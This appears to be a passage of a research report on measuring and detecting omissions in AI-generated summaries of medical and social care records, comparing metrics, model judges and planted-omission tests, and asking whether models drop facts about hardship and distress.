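Another approach is to turn the source into questions and see how many of them the summary can answer. QuestEval, by Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, does this without a human summary of the document. One model writes a question for each name and noun in the source, and another tries to answer the questions from the summary alone. Recall is

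Σ W(q) × (1 − u(q)) / Σ W(q)

where u(q) is the answering model's estimate of the probability that the summary contains no answer to question q, and W(q) is the question's weight. A further model sets the weights after training on news articles and their human summaries, to predict which questions such a summary would answer.

Suppose "Who visits on Sundays?" has a weight of 0.9 and "How long did she lie on the floor?" has a weight of 0.2. A summary that answers only the first question scores 0.9 / 1.1, or 82%. Scialom and colleagues acknowledge that importance depends on the reader, and give the example of a buyer and a seller who look for different things in the same contract. Weights learned from newspaper summaries are a poor guide to what a care official needs.

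QuestEval's recall score also counts a question as answered when the answer is wrong. If the summary wrongly stated that Mrs Calder lay on the floor for five minutes, the question about how long she lay there would still count as answered. A separate precision score is meant to catch such errors. Some facts may also never get a question, because the questions are built around names and nouns. "She lives alone in a ground-floor flat" might produce "Where does she live alone?", which a summary could answer with "a ground-floor flat" without mentioning that she lives alone.

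In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) deal with wrong answers by having a model answer every question from both texts and compare the answers. The method still depends on a person or model writing the right questions.

### Entailment

An entailment check tests whether one statement follows from another. "She fell twice in March" entails "She has fallen this year", but the second statement does not entail the first. To measure coverage, a program splits the source and the summary into single facts and checks whether anything in the summary entails each source fact.

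The entailment method that Dejl and colleagues tested has one main weakness: it compares facts one pair at a time, without the surrounding text. "A neighbour found her six hours later" means little without the fact that she had fallen and could not get up.

The number of comparisons also grows quickly. With r facts in the summary and c relevant facts in the source, the method needs 2rc + c(c − 1) comparisons. The second term comes from comparing the source facts with one another to find duplicates. The total is 1,590 for 12 summary facts and 30 source facts, and about 1.1 million for a 50-fact summary of a case file with 1,000 relevant facts.

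Small changes in wording are hard for these checks to detect. Karkehabadi and colleagues built 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which one version kept a fact and the other lost it, often through softer wording. In one pair, "nearly three quarters" of primary schools became "a large share". An entailment check separated the two versions with an AUROC of 0.640, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models were small, and a checker that accepts "a large share" as an adequate paraphrase would score lower on this test because it applies a looser standard.

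Their own method changes the source instead. It replaces the fact with a false alternative, such as "two thirds", and measures how much less probable a language model then finds the unchanged summary:

Δ = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's word fragments. A large drop in ℓ suggests that the summary depends on the fact, and a small drop suggests that the summary omits it. Averaging the drop over several false alternatives gave an AUROC of 0.764 to 0.825, depending on the model.

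However, rewording the source without changing its meaning also changed the probabilities. When the researchers subtracted that effect from the simpler version of the method, which uses one alternative per fact, AUROC fell from 0.713–0.779 to 0.591–0.624. Much of the signal therefore came from wording rather than meaning, which makes the method unsafe for summaries that paraphrase heavily.

### Completeness scores by language models

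The simplest method is to give a language model the texts and ask it to list what is missing. Dejl and colleagues compared this direct method with their other two on answers to questions based on contradictory Wikipedia passages. Human reviewers checked 50 outputs from the best version of each method. The direct method got the lists of covered and missing facts entirely right in 88% of cases, the question method in 66% and the entailment method in 48%.

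The advantage may not hold for long case files. On a second collection with longer texts, the question method did better with three of the five models tested. In a small manual review, the direct method sometimes failed to match statements with the same meaning but different wording. Its results also varied more with the choice of model.

Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, give the model a list of key facts first. For each fact, the model has to decide whether the summary conveys it and, if so, name the sentences that do. The score is

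completeness = key facts matched to the summary / all key facts

On news summaries, these scores correlated with human scores at 0.688 when people wrote the key facts and at 0.571 when GPT-4 wrote them. G-Eval, which has a model rate the summary as a whole, reached 0.314. The models are old and news articles are short, but the results support checking summaries against a list of key facts and having people help write that list.

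FineSurE counts every fact equally, so the council would have to run it separately on the critical facts. A high completeness score also doesn't mean the summary is accurate. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026), which uses FineSurE, treats faithfulness as a separate quality that these scores do not directly assess. Matching listed facts is also easier than noticing an omission without a list, which Fox and colleagues set out to test in model judges.

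### Finding gaps by distance

A hospital that wants to screen every new summary will not have a human-written summary or a hand-made fact list for each patient. EmbedKDECheck, which Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues published in 2025, does not need either. It converts pieces of the record and the summary into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It then uses a statistical technique called kernel density estimation to find parts of the record that lie far from anything in the summary.

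In the general form of the technique, the density at a record passage x is proportional to

(1/n) Σ K(distance from x to sᵢ / h)

where s₁ to sₙ are the pieces of the summary, K is a function that shrinks as distance grows, and h sets how quickly it shrinks. A passage with low density has no close counterpart in the summary, so it may be an omission.

The method takes little computation, but, as Lin and colleagues point out, it doesn't account for importance. If a summary left out both Mrs Calder's cat and her six hours on the floor, distance alone would not show which omission mattered more. The method may also miss facts that the summary has softened, because "some difficulty with mobility" may lie close to "fell twice in March".

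Karkehabadi and colleagues wrote their own English adaptation of EmbedKDECheck and found that it did no better than guessing on their 80 pairs (AUROC 0.501). The versions in each pair differed by only a few words, which is close to the worst case for a method based on distance. The method might do better when a summary drops a whole subject.

### Learning what clinicians include

OmitEHR, the detector that Lin and colleagues developed at Stanford, adds a measure of importance learned from past summaries. MED-OMIT, by Schumacher and colleagues, bases its measure on a list of possible diagnoses instead. Lin and colleagues used 5,000 hospital stays, with 2.9 million sentences of notes and the clinician's account of each stay from the discharge summary. OmitEHR works in four steps.

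1. A language model labels every sentence in the past notes by whether the clinician's account states it directly (5.9% of sentences), relates to it indirectly (30.5%) or does not reflect it (63.5%).
2. A smaller model learns to predict which sentences clinicians reflect in their accounts, from the wording, the position in the notes, how often the sentence recurs and the sentences around it.
3. For a new patient, this model ranks all the sentences and keeps the top 100.
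4. A language model checks those 100 against the new summary and flags any that it does not reflect.

Only the last step needs a large model for each new summary, so a check takes less than 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 US cents. The researchers compared OmitEHR with a full model pipeline, in which a language model scores the importance of every sentence, much as in Bedi and colleagues' CARE method. The table gives more detail on the review described earlier, in which two clinicians judged both systems' flags for 25 summaries.

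| | OmitEHR | Full model pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Flags reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 (56.4%) | 83 (33.2%) |
| Confirmed by both clinicians | 71 (28.4%) | 17 (6.8%) |

OmitEHR's flags were clearly more useful, although each clinician accepted fewer than three in ten of them. Most of the rejected flags concerned facts that a clinician considered unimportant. The exact percentages are uncertain because the clinicians saw no deliberately false flags, which would have shown how readily they accepted flags. Each flag also came with a note by a model that had been prompted to explain what the summary had not stated. Both systems' flags had these notes, so the comparison between the systems is more reliable than either percentage.

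These figures measure how often a warning was right (precision), but not what share of omissions produced a warning (recall). The precision could have been the same 56.4% whether each summary omitted 10 important facts or 50. To measure recall, the clinicians would have had to read every record in full, about 580 sentences per stay, which was beyond the researchers' resources.

The 100-sentence limit alone rules out high recall. In a larger test on 750 stays, the 100 top-ranked sentences included on average only 52% of those reflected in clinicians' own accounts. Better ranking could improve this only to a limited extent, because stays averaged about 219 such sentences. A hospital could check more sentences, but this would cost more.

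OmitEHR can also miss facts that the summary states more vaguely than the record, because the model can label these as indirectly related and OmitEHR does not flag sentences with that label. The model gave it to 25.1% of the 2,500 sentences checked for the 25 summaries. If a record describes two falls, for example, a mention of reduced mobility in the summary could be enough to prevent a warning.

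### What past summaries teach a detector to ignore

A detector trained on past summaries learns clinicians' habits, including bad ones. Suppose old hospital notes contain 1,000 sentences about patients' money worries, and clinicians' summaries reflected only 50 of them. The model will learn to rank such sentences near the bottom. If a new patient's notes record that she skips her insulin because she can't afford it, and the model treats this mainly as a sentence about money, it may leave the sentence out of the top 100. The detector would then never check whether the summary mentions it.

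Neither test would reveal this failure. The ranking test uses clinicians' past accounts as the correct answer, so a model that ignores what they ignored gets a better score. The clinicians who reviewed the flags saw only sentences that the detector had ranked highly. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that past summaries may not capture everything important, but they do not break their results down by subject, so their results don't show whether OmitEHR misses social hardship more often than other facts.

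The older studies that Kripalani and colleagues reviewed found that discharge summaries rarely mentioned counselling given to the patient or family. A check based on human-written summaries could therefore miss the same omission. The Pyramid method and QuestEval carry a similar risk because both take their weights from what people chose to write.

Using a general language model to rank the sentences may not solve the problem. In the full model pipeline, the prompt told the model to predict what a physician would include, which could lead it to reproduce the same habits. The ranking has to be based on relevance to the decision instead. For each of the ten outcomes in the care regulations, a council could check the ten most relevant sentences in a file, however rarely past summaries mentioned that outcome. This would take no more than the 100 checks OmitEHR uses.

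Before relying on a learned ranking, the council can also test it by counting how many of the critical facts on its lists reach the top 100. The council should count social facts, such as living alone, separately from medical ones, such as arthritis. The test needs long files, because a record as short as Mrs Calder's has fewer than 100 sentences and the detector would check them all.

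## Testing whether a model judge notices what is missing

The council can check 200 summaries by hand, but not every summary its officials will read. To screen them all, it would probably use a model judge, a language model prompted to assess another model's summary. A judge can miss omissions too, so the council needs to know its detection rate and false-alarm rate before relying on it. The usual way to measure these rates is to remove something from a text and see whether the judge reports it missing.

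### Finding deleted lines

The simplest test of this kind is *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025). It gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. The task involves no paraphrase and no judgement of importance, and a short program could find every missing line by comparing the two texts.

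The score, called F1, combines precision (here, the share of the listed lines that really were missing) with recall (the share of the missing lines that the model listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If ten lines are missing and a model lists eight, six of them correctly, precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is 67%.

The best model at finding deleted lines, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on code. Added text was much easier to find. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting any, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on code. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which matters because a fairly good summary may omit only one critical fact.

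Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model decides which parts of its input to use. For each fragment of the input, the model calculates a weight:

weight of fragment i = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here kᵢ is a list of numbers, called a key, that represents fragment i, q is a list that represents the information to be found, and d is the length of each list. A deleted line has no key in the copy, so it can't receive a high weight. Because the weights always add up to 1, the model gives weight to the remaining lines even when none of them match.

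To test this explanation, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and two weaker models had larger relative improvements. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show how many lines are missing and where. The council couldn't use such markers, because anyone who could place them would already know what the summary had left out.

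Newer models have largely surpassed these scores. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper about making evaluations reproducible, reran the test on Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. On code it scored 23% with one version of the evaluation program and 45% with the other. If attention is the obstacle, models can evidently work around it on simple texts. But Fu and colleagues had already warned that solving their test would not show that a model can handle omissions in general, because the test covers only deleted lines and supplies the complete original for comparison.

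Omissions are harder for a judge to notice when it must work out what should be there. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers, such as synonyms of a word. When two words were missing, the models recovered them only 10–15% of the time, although they readily suggested wrong additions to complete lists. A stronger model reliably detected words that didn't belong, but it suggested the missing words no more often than it suggested the same words when nothing was missing.

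### Building notes with one known gap

A judge of summaries has to compare a long record with a short text that rightly omits most of it. Fox and colleagues built the most detailed test of this task so far, using the audited fact lists from medical consultations described earlier. They took a clinical note for each consultation, repaired it until it conveyed the facts on the list, then made a second version of this "clean twin" with one deliberate error. The error is a removed fact in 298 of the 500 pairs and an addition or alteration in the other 202.

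Removing a fact proved difficult. The team made 126 new attempts to delete every trace of a fact, and 55 of them (44%) failed a check by two models from different developers. In 29 cases the fact was still there in some form, and in 28 the note no longer read naturally. Some deletions also took other facts with them. (One attempt could fail for several reasons.)

The biggest cause that the team identified was its choice of targets. Some targets covered several things, such as a patient's "past surgical and medical history", which has no single place in a note. Facts were also repeated within the clinical notes. Of the 1,791 that the team located, 32% appeared in more than one place.

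The team therefore also built pairs in which part of the fact remains. The table gives the number of each kind among the 293 omission pairs used in the main results, with a matching example based on Mrs Calder's six hours on the floor.

| What survives | Pairs | Equivalent in a summary about Mrs Calder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | The summary mentions her falls but not the time on the floor |
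| A fragment | 86 | "After one fall she needed help to get up" |
| A full restatement elsewhere | 57 | The six hours are missing under "Safety at home" but appear under "Social contacts" |

The last kind is arguably not an omission, because someone who reads the whole note will still learn the fact. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs the team built, the removed statement and the surviving one were under different headings. The council should score such cases the same way for a model judge as for its human raters.

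### How the judges performed

Fox and colleagues tested eight judges, all using the same GPT model. The judges covered every combination of three choices: whether the researchers told the judge to look only for unsupported statements or also for missing information, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether they asked it once or eight times.

The first measure is how often a judge rates the flawed note below the clean version, with ties counted as half. A judge that always gives both notes the same rating scores 50%, the same as guessing at random. The eight judges scored between 79% and 94% when the flaw was added or altered content, but only between 50% and 63% when it was an omission.

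Even 63% overstates what such a judge could do for the council, which would have only one summary of each record and no perfect version to compare it with. The judge's usefulness there depends on how often it flags a single flawed note and how often it flags a sound one. Of the eight judges, the one that did best on the paired measure flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the sound ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One of the yes-or-no judges flagged 40.3% of the notes with an omission, but also 31.8% of the sound ones.

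### Remedies that did not work

Three changes each helped a little on the paired measure: asking the judge to look for missing information, using a score, and asking eight times. Together they raised the measure from 50% to 63%, but the judge still could not identify flawed notes when assessing them one at a time.

Changing the wording of the judge's prompt had a limited effect. The team's company already used a judge whose prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting this line reduced the share of omissions detected from 16.4% to 13.1%, while replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the share to 25.6%. The instruction was worth adding, but the judge flagged 12.1% of sound notes with all three versions of the prompt.

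The team then used an optimiser. This program runs a prompt on examples, has a model rewrite the prompt based on the mistakes, and keeps rewrites that score better. One rewritten prompt gained 5.2 percentage points on the 20 consultations used to choose it, but was 2.3 points worse than the original on 47 consultations that the optimiser had not used, so the apparent improvement was probably noise. If the council tunes a judge's prompt, it should set some records aside, test the final prompt on them once, and report only that result.

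### Checking one fact at a time

It helped to ask the judge about specific facts instead of asking whether anything was missing. A judge asked whether a note mentions the patient's penicillin allergy has something definite to look for. Fox and colleagues built this approach into a pipeline of model calls.

1. One call lists the important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note. The average was 39 facts.
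2. A second call removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest with the written rubric.
3. A third call sees the note and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. A fourth call looks again for the facts marked absent. It can restore one only by quoting the words of the note that convey it.
5. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

How the verdicts on individual facts are combined matters as much as the list of facts. In a test on 47 consultations, the average coverage score was 95.3% for sound notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. A cut-off on the average that flagged 2.1% of sound notes caught 7.6% of notes with an omission. Flagging every note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same verdicts and the same false-alarm rate.

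The importance grade of each missing fact also matters. When the team extended the rule to supporting facts, the rule caught 59.0% of flawed notes but also flagged 35.7% of sound ones. Sound summaries leave out many supporting facts, so a judge that reports every omission would give officials too many unnecessary warnings.

The second method used one of the optimiser's early prompts, which told the judge to list the important facts and then check each one. The prompt had performed poorly when the judge was given no room to reason before answering. When the researchers reran the same prompt with a large allowance for reasoning, the judge gave nearly all sound notes 10 out of 10, so they could flag any note that scored lower. They ran it three times on each note and took the majority verdict.

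| Judge | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Score for accuracy and completeness, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Hand-written prompt with eight worked examples | 8.4% | 2.7% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Optimiser's prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The pipeline cost about 45 US cents per note, roughly ten times as much as the single prompt, but its warnings include the missing fact and its grade, so a reviewer knows what to look for. The rule for the single prompt uses only the score.

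Neither method worked on the 57 notes in which facts survived elsewhere in the text. The pipeline flagged none of them and the optimiser's prompt flagged four. The pipeline was also poor at detecting added or altered content, because an invented statement doesn't make any listed fact absent. A council that used the pipeline would need a second judge to look for false statements.

### What this would mean for the council

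In the council's test, 48 of the 200 summaries lacked a critical fact. Suppose both methods performed as well on these summaries as on the medical notes.

| | Pipeline | Optimiser's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed summaries found, of 48 | 12 | 18 |
| Flawed summaries missed | 36 | 30 |
| Sound summaries flagged, of 152 | 4 | 9 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 75% | 67% |

Most of the warnings would be worth reading, but a summary without a warning would be only slightly safer than an unchecked one. A critical fact is missing from 24% of all the summaries, from 36 of the 184 (20%) that the pipeline passes, and from 30 of the 173 (17%) that the optimiser's prompt passes.

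These estimates may be too low, because they include medical notes that had lost only a supporting or peripheral fact. When the notes had lost a critical fact, the pipeline caught 39.7% of the omissions and the optimiser's prompt caught 58.9%. All 48 of the council's flawed summaries lacked a critical fact, so at those rates the pipeline would find about 19 of them and the prompt about 28. Even the prompt would miss about 20, so the council couldn't tell officials that a summary without a warning was complete.

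### Objections to the medical test

One objection is that the test resembles the pipeline it evaluates. In both, the same model lists facts from the transcript. The researchers then removed one fact to make the test, and the pipeline looks for a missing one. The pipeline might therefore be good at finding the kind of omission that its designers created.

Some evidence weakens this objection. A cruder method, with different prompts and a different model listing the facts, did as well as the pipeline on the paired measure. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and an ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. But the physician was the study's lead author, and no independent clinicians have labelled the omissions. Only a test on omissions that arose naturally could settle the question.

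The ordinary judges were also at a disadvantage because most had to answer without reasoning, whereas many current models reason by default. When Fox and colleagues gave a plain judge a large allowance for reasoning, its paired score on omissions rose from 57.0% to 67.0%, which closed about half the gap to the 78.6% achieved by a simpler version of the pipeline. When the prompt also included the pipeline's fact list, a judge that still gave one overall score reached 69.9%. Judging each fact separately therefore improves the score beyond what reasoning and a list achieve. However, the team didn't test whether a plain prompt with reasoning could flag single notes as well as the optimiser's prompt does, so the council should include a plain prompt with reasoning in its own comparison.

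The finding that ordinary judges can't pick out flawed notes at all also depends on the model. A plain Gemini judge that scored accuracy and completeness caught about 20% of notes with an omission, while flagging between 0.9% and 3.6% of sound ones. The GPT model did far worse with the same prompt, but Gemini could not run with reasoning switched off, so the two judges differed in reasoning as well as in model. Gemini was still much better at detecting added or altered content than omissions, so the gap between the two kinds of error seems robust.

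The most practical objection comes from the team's test of both methods on 261 real notes, written by commercial scribes and taken from its census. The census had confirmed an omission in 87 of them and no error in the other 174. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with an omission and 22.4% of the others, while the optimiser's prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. If the prompt's rates applied to the council's summaries, the judge would find 41 of the 48 flawed ones but also flag 67 of the 152 sound ones.

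Some of those false alarms may be real omissions that the census missed, and unlike the clean twins, the notes had not been repaired. Even so, Fox and colleagues conclude that neither method's threshold carries over to real notes, so each user must set a new one. With a new threshold, the optimiser's prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and flagged 5.2% of the others. They have not yet found a comparable setting for the pipeline, but 34 of its 45 correct flags identified the same missing fact that the census had confirmed.

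The team designed the pipeline, and its company, Composo, sells tools for evaluating AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary judges fail and that a more elaborate method works. The team has released the note pairs, the prompts and the judges' verdicts, so others can check most of the results, but it has withheld the scribes' notes for licensing reasons. It also reported several results that make its own method look worse, including those on real notes, though independent replication would be more reassuring than either the released material or these results.

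### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Independent evidence comes from a different task, answering patients' questions. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether model judges could recognise incomplete answers from chatbots. They used two collections. One contains 540 answers about young adults' mental health and pregnancy care, in which clinicians marked omissions and graded the harm each could cause. The other covers general health, and a model applied criteria that clinicians wrote.

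The researchers tested three judge models with several kinds of instructions, from a simple three-point scale to a checklist for each question. AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, so the judges would have saved them almost no work.

Adding worked examples to the prompt made some judges look much better. With examples, one judge detected 47% of the incomplete answers in the general collection, up from 4%. But it also flagged more of the complete answers, and its ability to tell the two apart improved much less. The rise in detection came mainly from flagging more answers overall, so a supplier that advertised only that rise would overstate the improvement.

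DeLucia and colleagues also compared the reasons. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they identified the same main omission in only about a quarter of cases, and entirely different ones in 30%. One answer concerned lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge wanted a list of symptoms and conditions that would make exercise unsafe. If software had rewritten the answer to satisfy the judge, the clinician's warning would still have been missing. (Another model sorted the reasons into these categories, so the shares are approximate.)

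In this study, checklists written by a model did no better than chance on the answers about mental health and pregnancy, probably because a chatbot's answer is not based on a record. The model had to decide what a good answer should contain, and clinicians had different ideas. The case for listing facts is stronger when they come from a record such as Mrs Calder's, because a second person can check that every fact on the list is there. People still have to agree on which facts are critical.

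### Planting omissions of hardship and distress

None of these tests used social care records, and a judge that detects a missing drug allergy may not detect that a summary has left out a woman's fear of her son. The council can test this by removing such facts from its own summaries and checking whether the judge detects the omissions.

The council's 200 hand-checked summaries are a useful start, but they contain only 60 missing critical facts, of which perhaps a handful concern distress. The council can create as many more examples as it needs by deliberately removing critical facts from summaries.

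1. **Prepare sound summaries.** Take summaries by the tool and repair them until they convey every critical fact on the list. Otherwise the judge may flag a real omission and the council will count it as a false alarm.
2. **Choose the facts.** From each record, pick one critical fact about hardship or distress, such as "skips meals to pay for heating" or "cries when anyone mentions going home". Pick a practical fact of the same grade from the same record, such as "cannot lift a pan", for comparison.
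3. **Remove one fact at a time.** Find every sentence that states or implies the fact, delete those words and repair the grammar, changing nothing else. Each record now has a sound summary and two flawed ones.
4. **Add softened versions.** In some copies, replace the fact with something vaguer, so that "cries when anyone mentions going home" becomes "has some worries about discharge". Score these separately.
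5. **Check the edits.** Someone who didn't make them should confirm that the fact has really gone, that no other fact went with it and that the summary reads naturally.
6. **Run the judge as officials would use it.** Use the same model, prompt and reasoning setting, show it one summary at a time with the record, and repeat the test to see how much the verdicts vary.
7. **Count a catch only if the judge names the planted fact.** A warning about the wrong omission would send an official to the wrong page.

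The council should prepare more edits than it needs. If complete removals fail as often as they did for Fox and colleagues, the council would need about 180 attempts to produce 100 usable edits. Social care summaries may contain less repetition than clinical notes, but distress can be harder to remove cleanly because it tends to affect the wording of the sentences around it.

The judge's instructions also need reviewing before the test. The medical rubric can grade "lives alone" as supporting, and the pipeline flags only critical facts. The judge could therefore correctly find that a summary doesn't say Mrs Calder lives alone without the pipeline raising a warning. The optimiser's prompt lists social circumstances and mental health risk as things to check when they affect care, but it also tells the judge to grade the consequences of an error, "not the emotional intensity of the consultation".

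That is sensible advice for a medical note, but under the English regulations distress can determine the outcome of a care assessment. The council should therefore give the judge its own rubric, with examples in which distress is critical.

Suppose the council has 100 records, each with both kinds of omission. The judge catches 45 of the missing practical facts and 30 of the missing facts about hardship or distress. It catches both in 20 records, only the practical fact in 25, and only the fact about hardship or distress in 10. By the exact McNemar test, a judge equally likely to catch either kind would produce a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 in about one test in 60, so this judge is probably worse at noticing missing hardship and distress.

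Such a judge could make a summarising tool look even-handed when it omits more facts about distress than practical facts. If the tool omitted 20 practical facts and 30 about distress, a judge with these detection rates would report nine of each. The council would have to improve the judge, or have people check the facts about distress, before using the judge to compare the two kinds of omission.

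To estimate how many warnings the judge will raise in daily use, the council can run it on the 200 unrepaired summaries, whose omissions the raters have already found. The council can't use planted omissions for this, because real summaries are less complete than repaired ones. It should use half of the 200 summaries to set the threshold and the other half to measure the detection and false-alarm rates. All the summaries about one person should go in the same half.

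## Testing whether hardship and distress are lost more than other details

The council can use its 200 hand-checked summaries to test whether its tool omits hardship and distress more often than medical facts. No published study appears to have counted, by subject, what models leave out of real welfare records. The nearest evidence comes from health care, and it is mixed.

### More symptoms on the page, fewer interventions

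The largest study found that ambient scribes recorded more distress. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared the notes of 20,302 annual check-ups at two health systems in Massachusetts. Ambient scribes drafted a quarter of the notes. The rest came from visits with a human scribe, visits without a scribe in the same period, and visits without one the year before. The researchers matched patients on age, sex, race and any earlier diagnosis of depression. GPT-4o scored each note from 0 to 10 on six groups of psychiatric symptoms, two of which appear below.

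| | Ambient scribe | Human scribe | No scribe, same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings, such as fear (average score) | 2.05 | 1.79 | 1.57 |
| Social difficulties (average score) | 1.70 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Average length in characters | 13,629 | 16,252 | 7,932 |
| Visits with a depression diagnosis, antidepressant or mental health referral | 14% | 17% | 17% |

The ambient scribes' notes scored highest on all six groups. They may have scored higher than notes written without a scribe partly because they were longer, but human scribes' notes were even longer and scored lower.

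This is evidence against the idea that scribes generally leave out distress. However, the researchers had no recordings, so they could not compare the notes with what patients said. If patients talk more freely to a doctor who isn't typing, a scribe could record more distress than a doctor would and still omit a larger share of what patients said. Most of the patients were also well, with an average score of 1.2 on a depression questionnaire with a maximum of 27.

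After adjustment for patients' backgrounds, the odds of an intervention were 17% lower with an ambient scribe than without one (odds ratio 0.83, 95% interval 0.72 to 0.95). Most of the difference came from diagnosis codes, which doctors entered at 9% of visits with a scribe and 12% without. Prescriptions and referrals hardly differed. Castro and colleagues suggest that automation may make clinicians less active, but they had no data on individual clinicians, and early adopters may have treated depression differently anyway. The result suggests that recording distress does not guarantee that clinicians will respond to it.

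### What clinicians say is missing

According to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026), a review led from the University of Edinburgh found that scribes' notes leave out the patient's narrative, values and concerns, along with small talk from which a doctor can learn a great deal. The reviewers drew on 27 articles, 13 of them empirical, and acknowledged that their analysis of risks rests largely on editorials and opinion pieces. The review therefore gives reasons to look for this loss but doesn't estimate how often it happens. *Beyond Time Saved*, a paper on how to evaluate these tools, likewise treats the loss of narrative as a hypothesis to test and not an established harm.

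The review and the Massachusetts study can both be right. If a man says he has slept in a chair since his wife died because he can't face the bed, a note that reads "low mood, poor sleep" records two symptoms but leaves out his account of them.

Clinicians disagree about whether such losses matter. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, Engan, Landstad and colleagues (2026) asked 31 Norwegian doctors and psychologists about an AI scribe they had used for four weeks. One complained that it filtered out talk about upbringing and conflicts, while another was glad that it left out small talk. The clinicians rated thoroughness lowest of eight qualities, though still at 3.9 out of 5.

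In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), eight psychiatrists in Dubai tried an AI scribe with actors playing patients. One psychiatrist was glad that the note left out moments such as a patient crying and the doctor offering comfort, and the researchers agreed that this was appropriate. That may be true for a psychiatrist's note, but a woman's crying could be important evidence for an official deciding whether she can cope at home.

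### Scores by topic in psychiatric interviews

*AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* (Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring loss by topic. It checked reports by interviewers and reports by software that used GPT-4 against recordings of six simulated psychiatric interviews in Berlin, using a list of 209 possible items. The software missed an average of 33.5 items per interview and the interviewers missed 6.3. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for some of the topics.

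| Topic | Software | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Family history | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medical history | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Medication | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Social history | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Psychiatric history | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Psychopathology (mood, thinking, memory and similar signs) | 0.50 | 0.94 |

Both the software and the humans did worse on social history than on medical history. The software scored below the humans by 0.12 on social history, 0.08 on medical history and 0.44 on psychopathology. These results suggest that social facts are harder for everyone to record and that the software had particular trouble with signs that require interpretation.

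Invented statements lower F1 as well as omissions, so these figures are not omission rates. In one interview, the human report recorded passive death wishes but no suicidal thoughts or plans, while the software wrote only that suicidality was present. The averages are also very uncertain because they come from only six interviews.

One pair of reports shows why "distress" and "hardship" need separate counts. A student told the interviewer that she often felt lonely and had been unable to attend her seminars for months. Of these two details, the software's report included only the loneliness, and the human-written report included only the missed seminars.

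### Housing, money, abuse and carers

None of these studies gives an omission rate for housing, money, abuse or the strain on carers, and the researchers' categories often don't cover them. Mehri and colleagues listed what was missing from the 20 least complete of their 292 model-written discharge summaries. Ten lacked the clinical course and nine lacked the management plan, but no category on the list covers the patient's home or family.

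Fox and colleagues sorted the errors in their census of scribes into 17 groups. The only group close to hardship contains 16 findings about missing advice on staying off work or sick notes. The models that checked the findings rated 3 of these 16 as highly important, compared with 71 of the 111 findings about allergies and medication. No group covers abuse or debt, but this doesn't show that the scribes recorded such things reliably, since the consultations may rarely have mentioned them and most of the searches targeted other kinds of error.

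Models can find many social facts when asked about them specifically. In *A large language model-based approach to quantifying the effects of social determinants*, researchers asked a model about 23 factors, such as social support and substance use, in notes on people being considered for a liver transplant. Its answers had an average accuracy of 86% when checked against experts' readings of 101 notes. *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records* reports that a smaller, older model did well on living conditions and marital status in hospital notes but worse on housing and income. The researchers link the weaker results to scarce training examples and varied wording. Money trouble, for example, can appear as "behind with the rent" or "we eat at my sister's". Finding a fact on request is easier than choosing to include it in a short summary, so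 these results don't show how often summaries omit such facts.

### Changes of emotional tone

The best figures on how summaries soften emotion come from news. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that three browsers' AI summaries were more neutral than the original in 34.8% of negative articles, and more negative in 8.8% of neutral ones. The summaries toned down anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it, but reduced fear in only 21.2% of the articles that expressed it and added fear to 11.7% of those that did not.

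Toning down the emotion in a case file can remove evidence, such as an applicant's terror of going home, even though doing so may help the reader of an angry article. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) covers life-story interviews, which are closer to case files than articles are. Psychologists who reviewed models' summaries of these interviews found that the models gave too little emphasis to emotionally weighty events.

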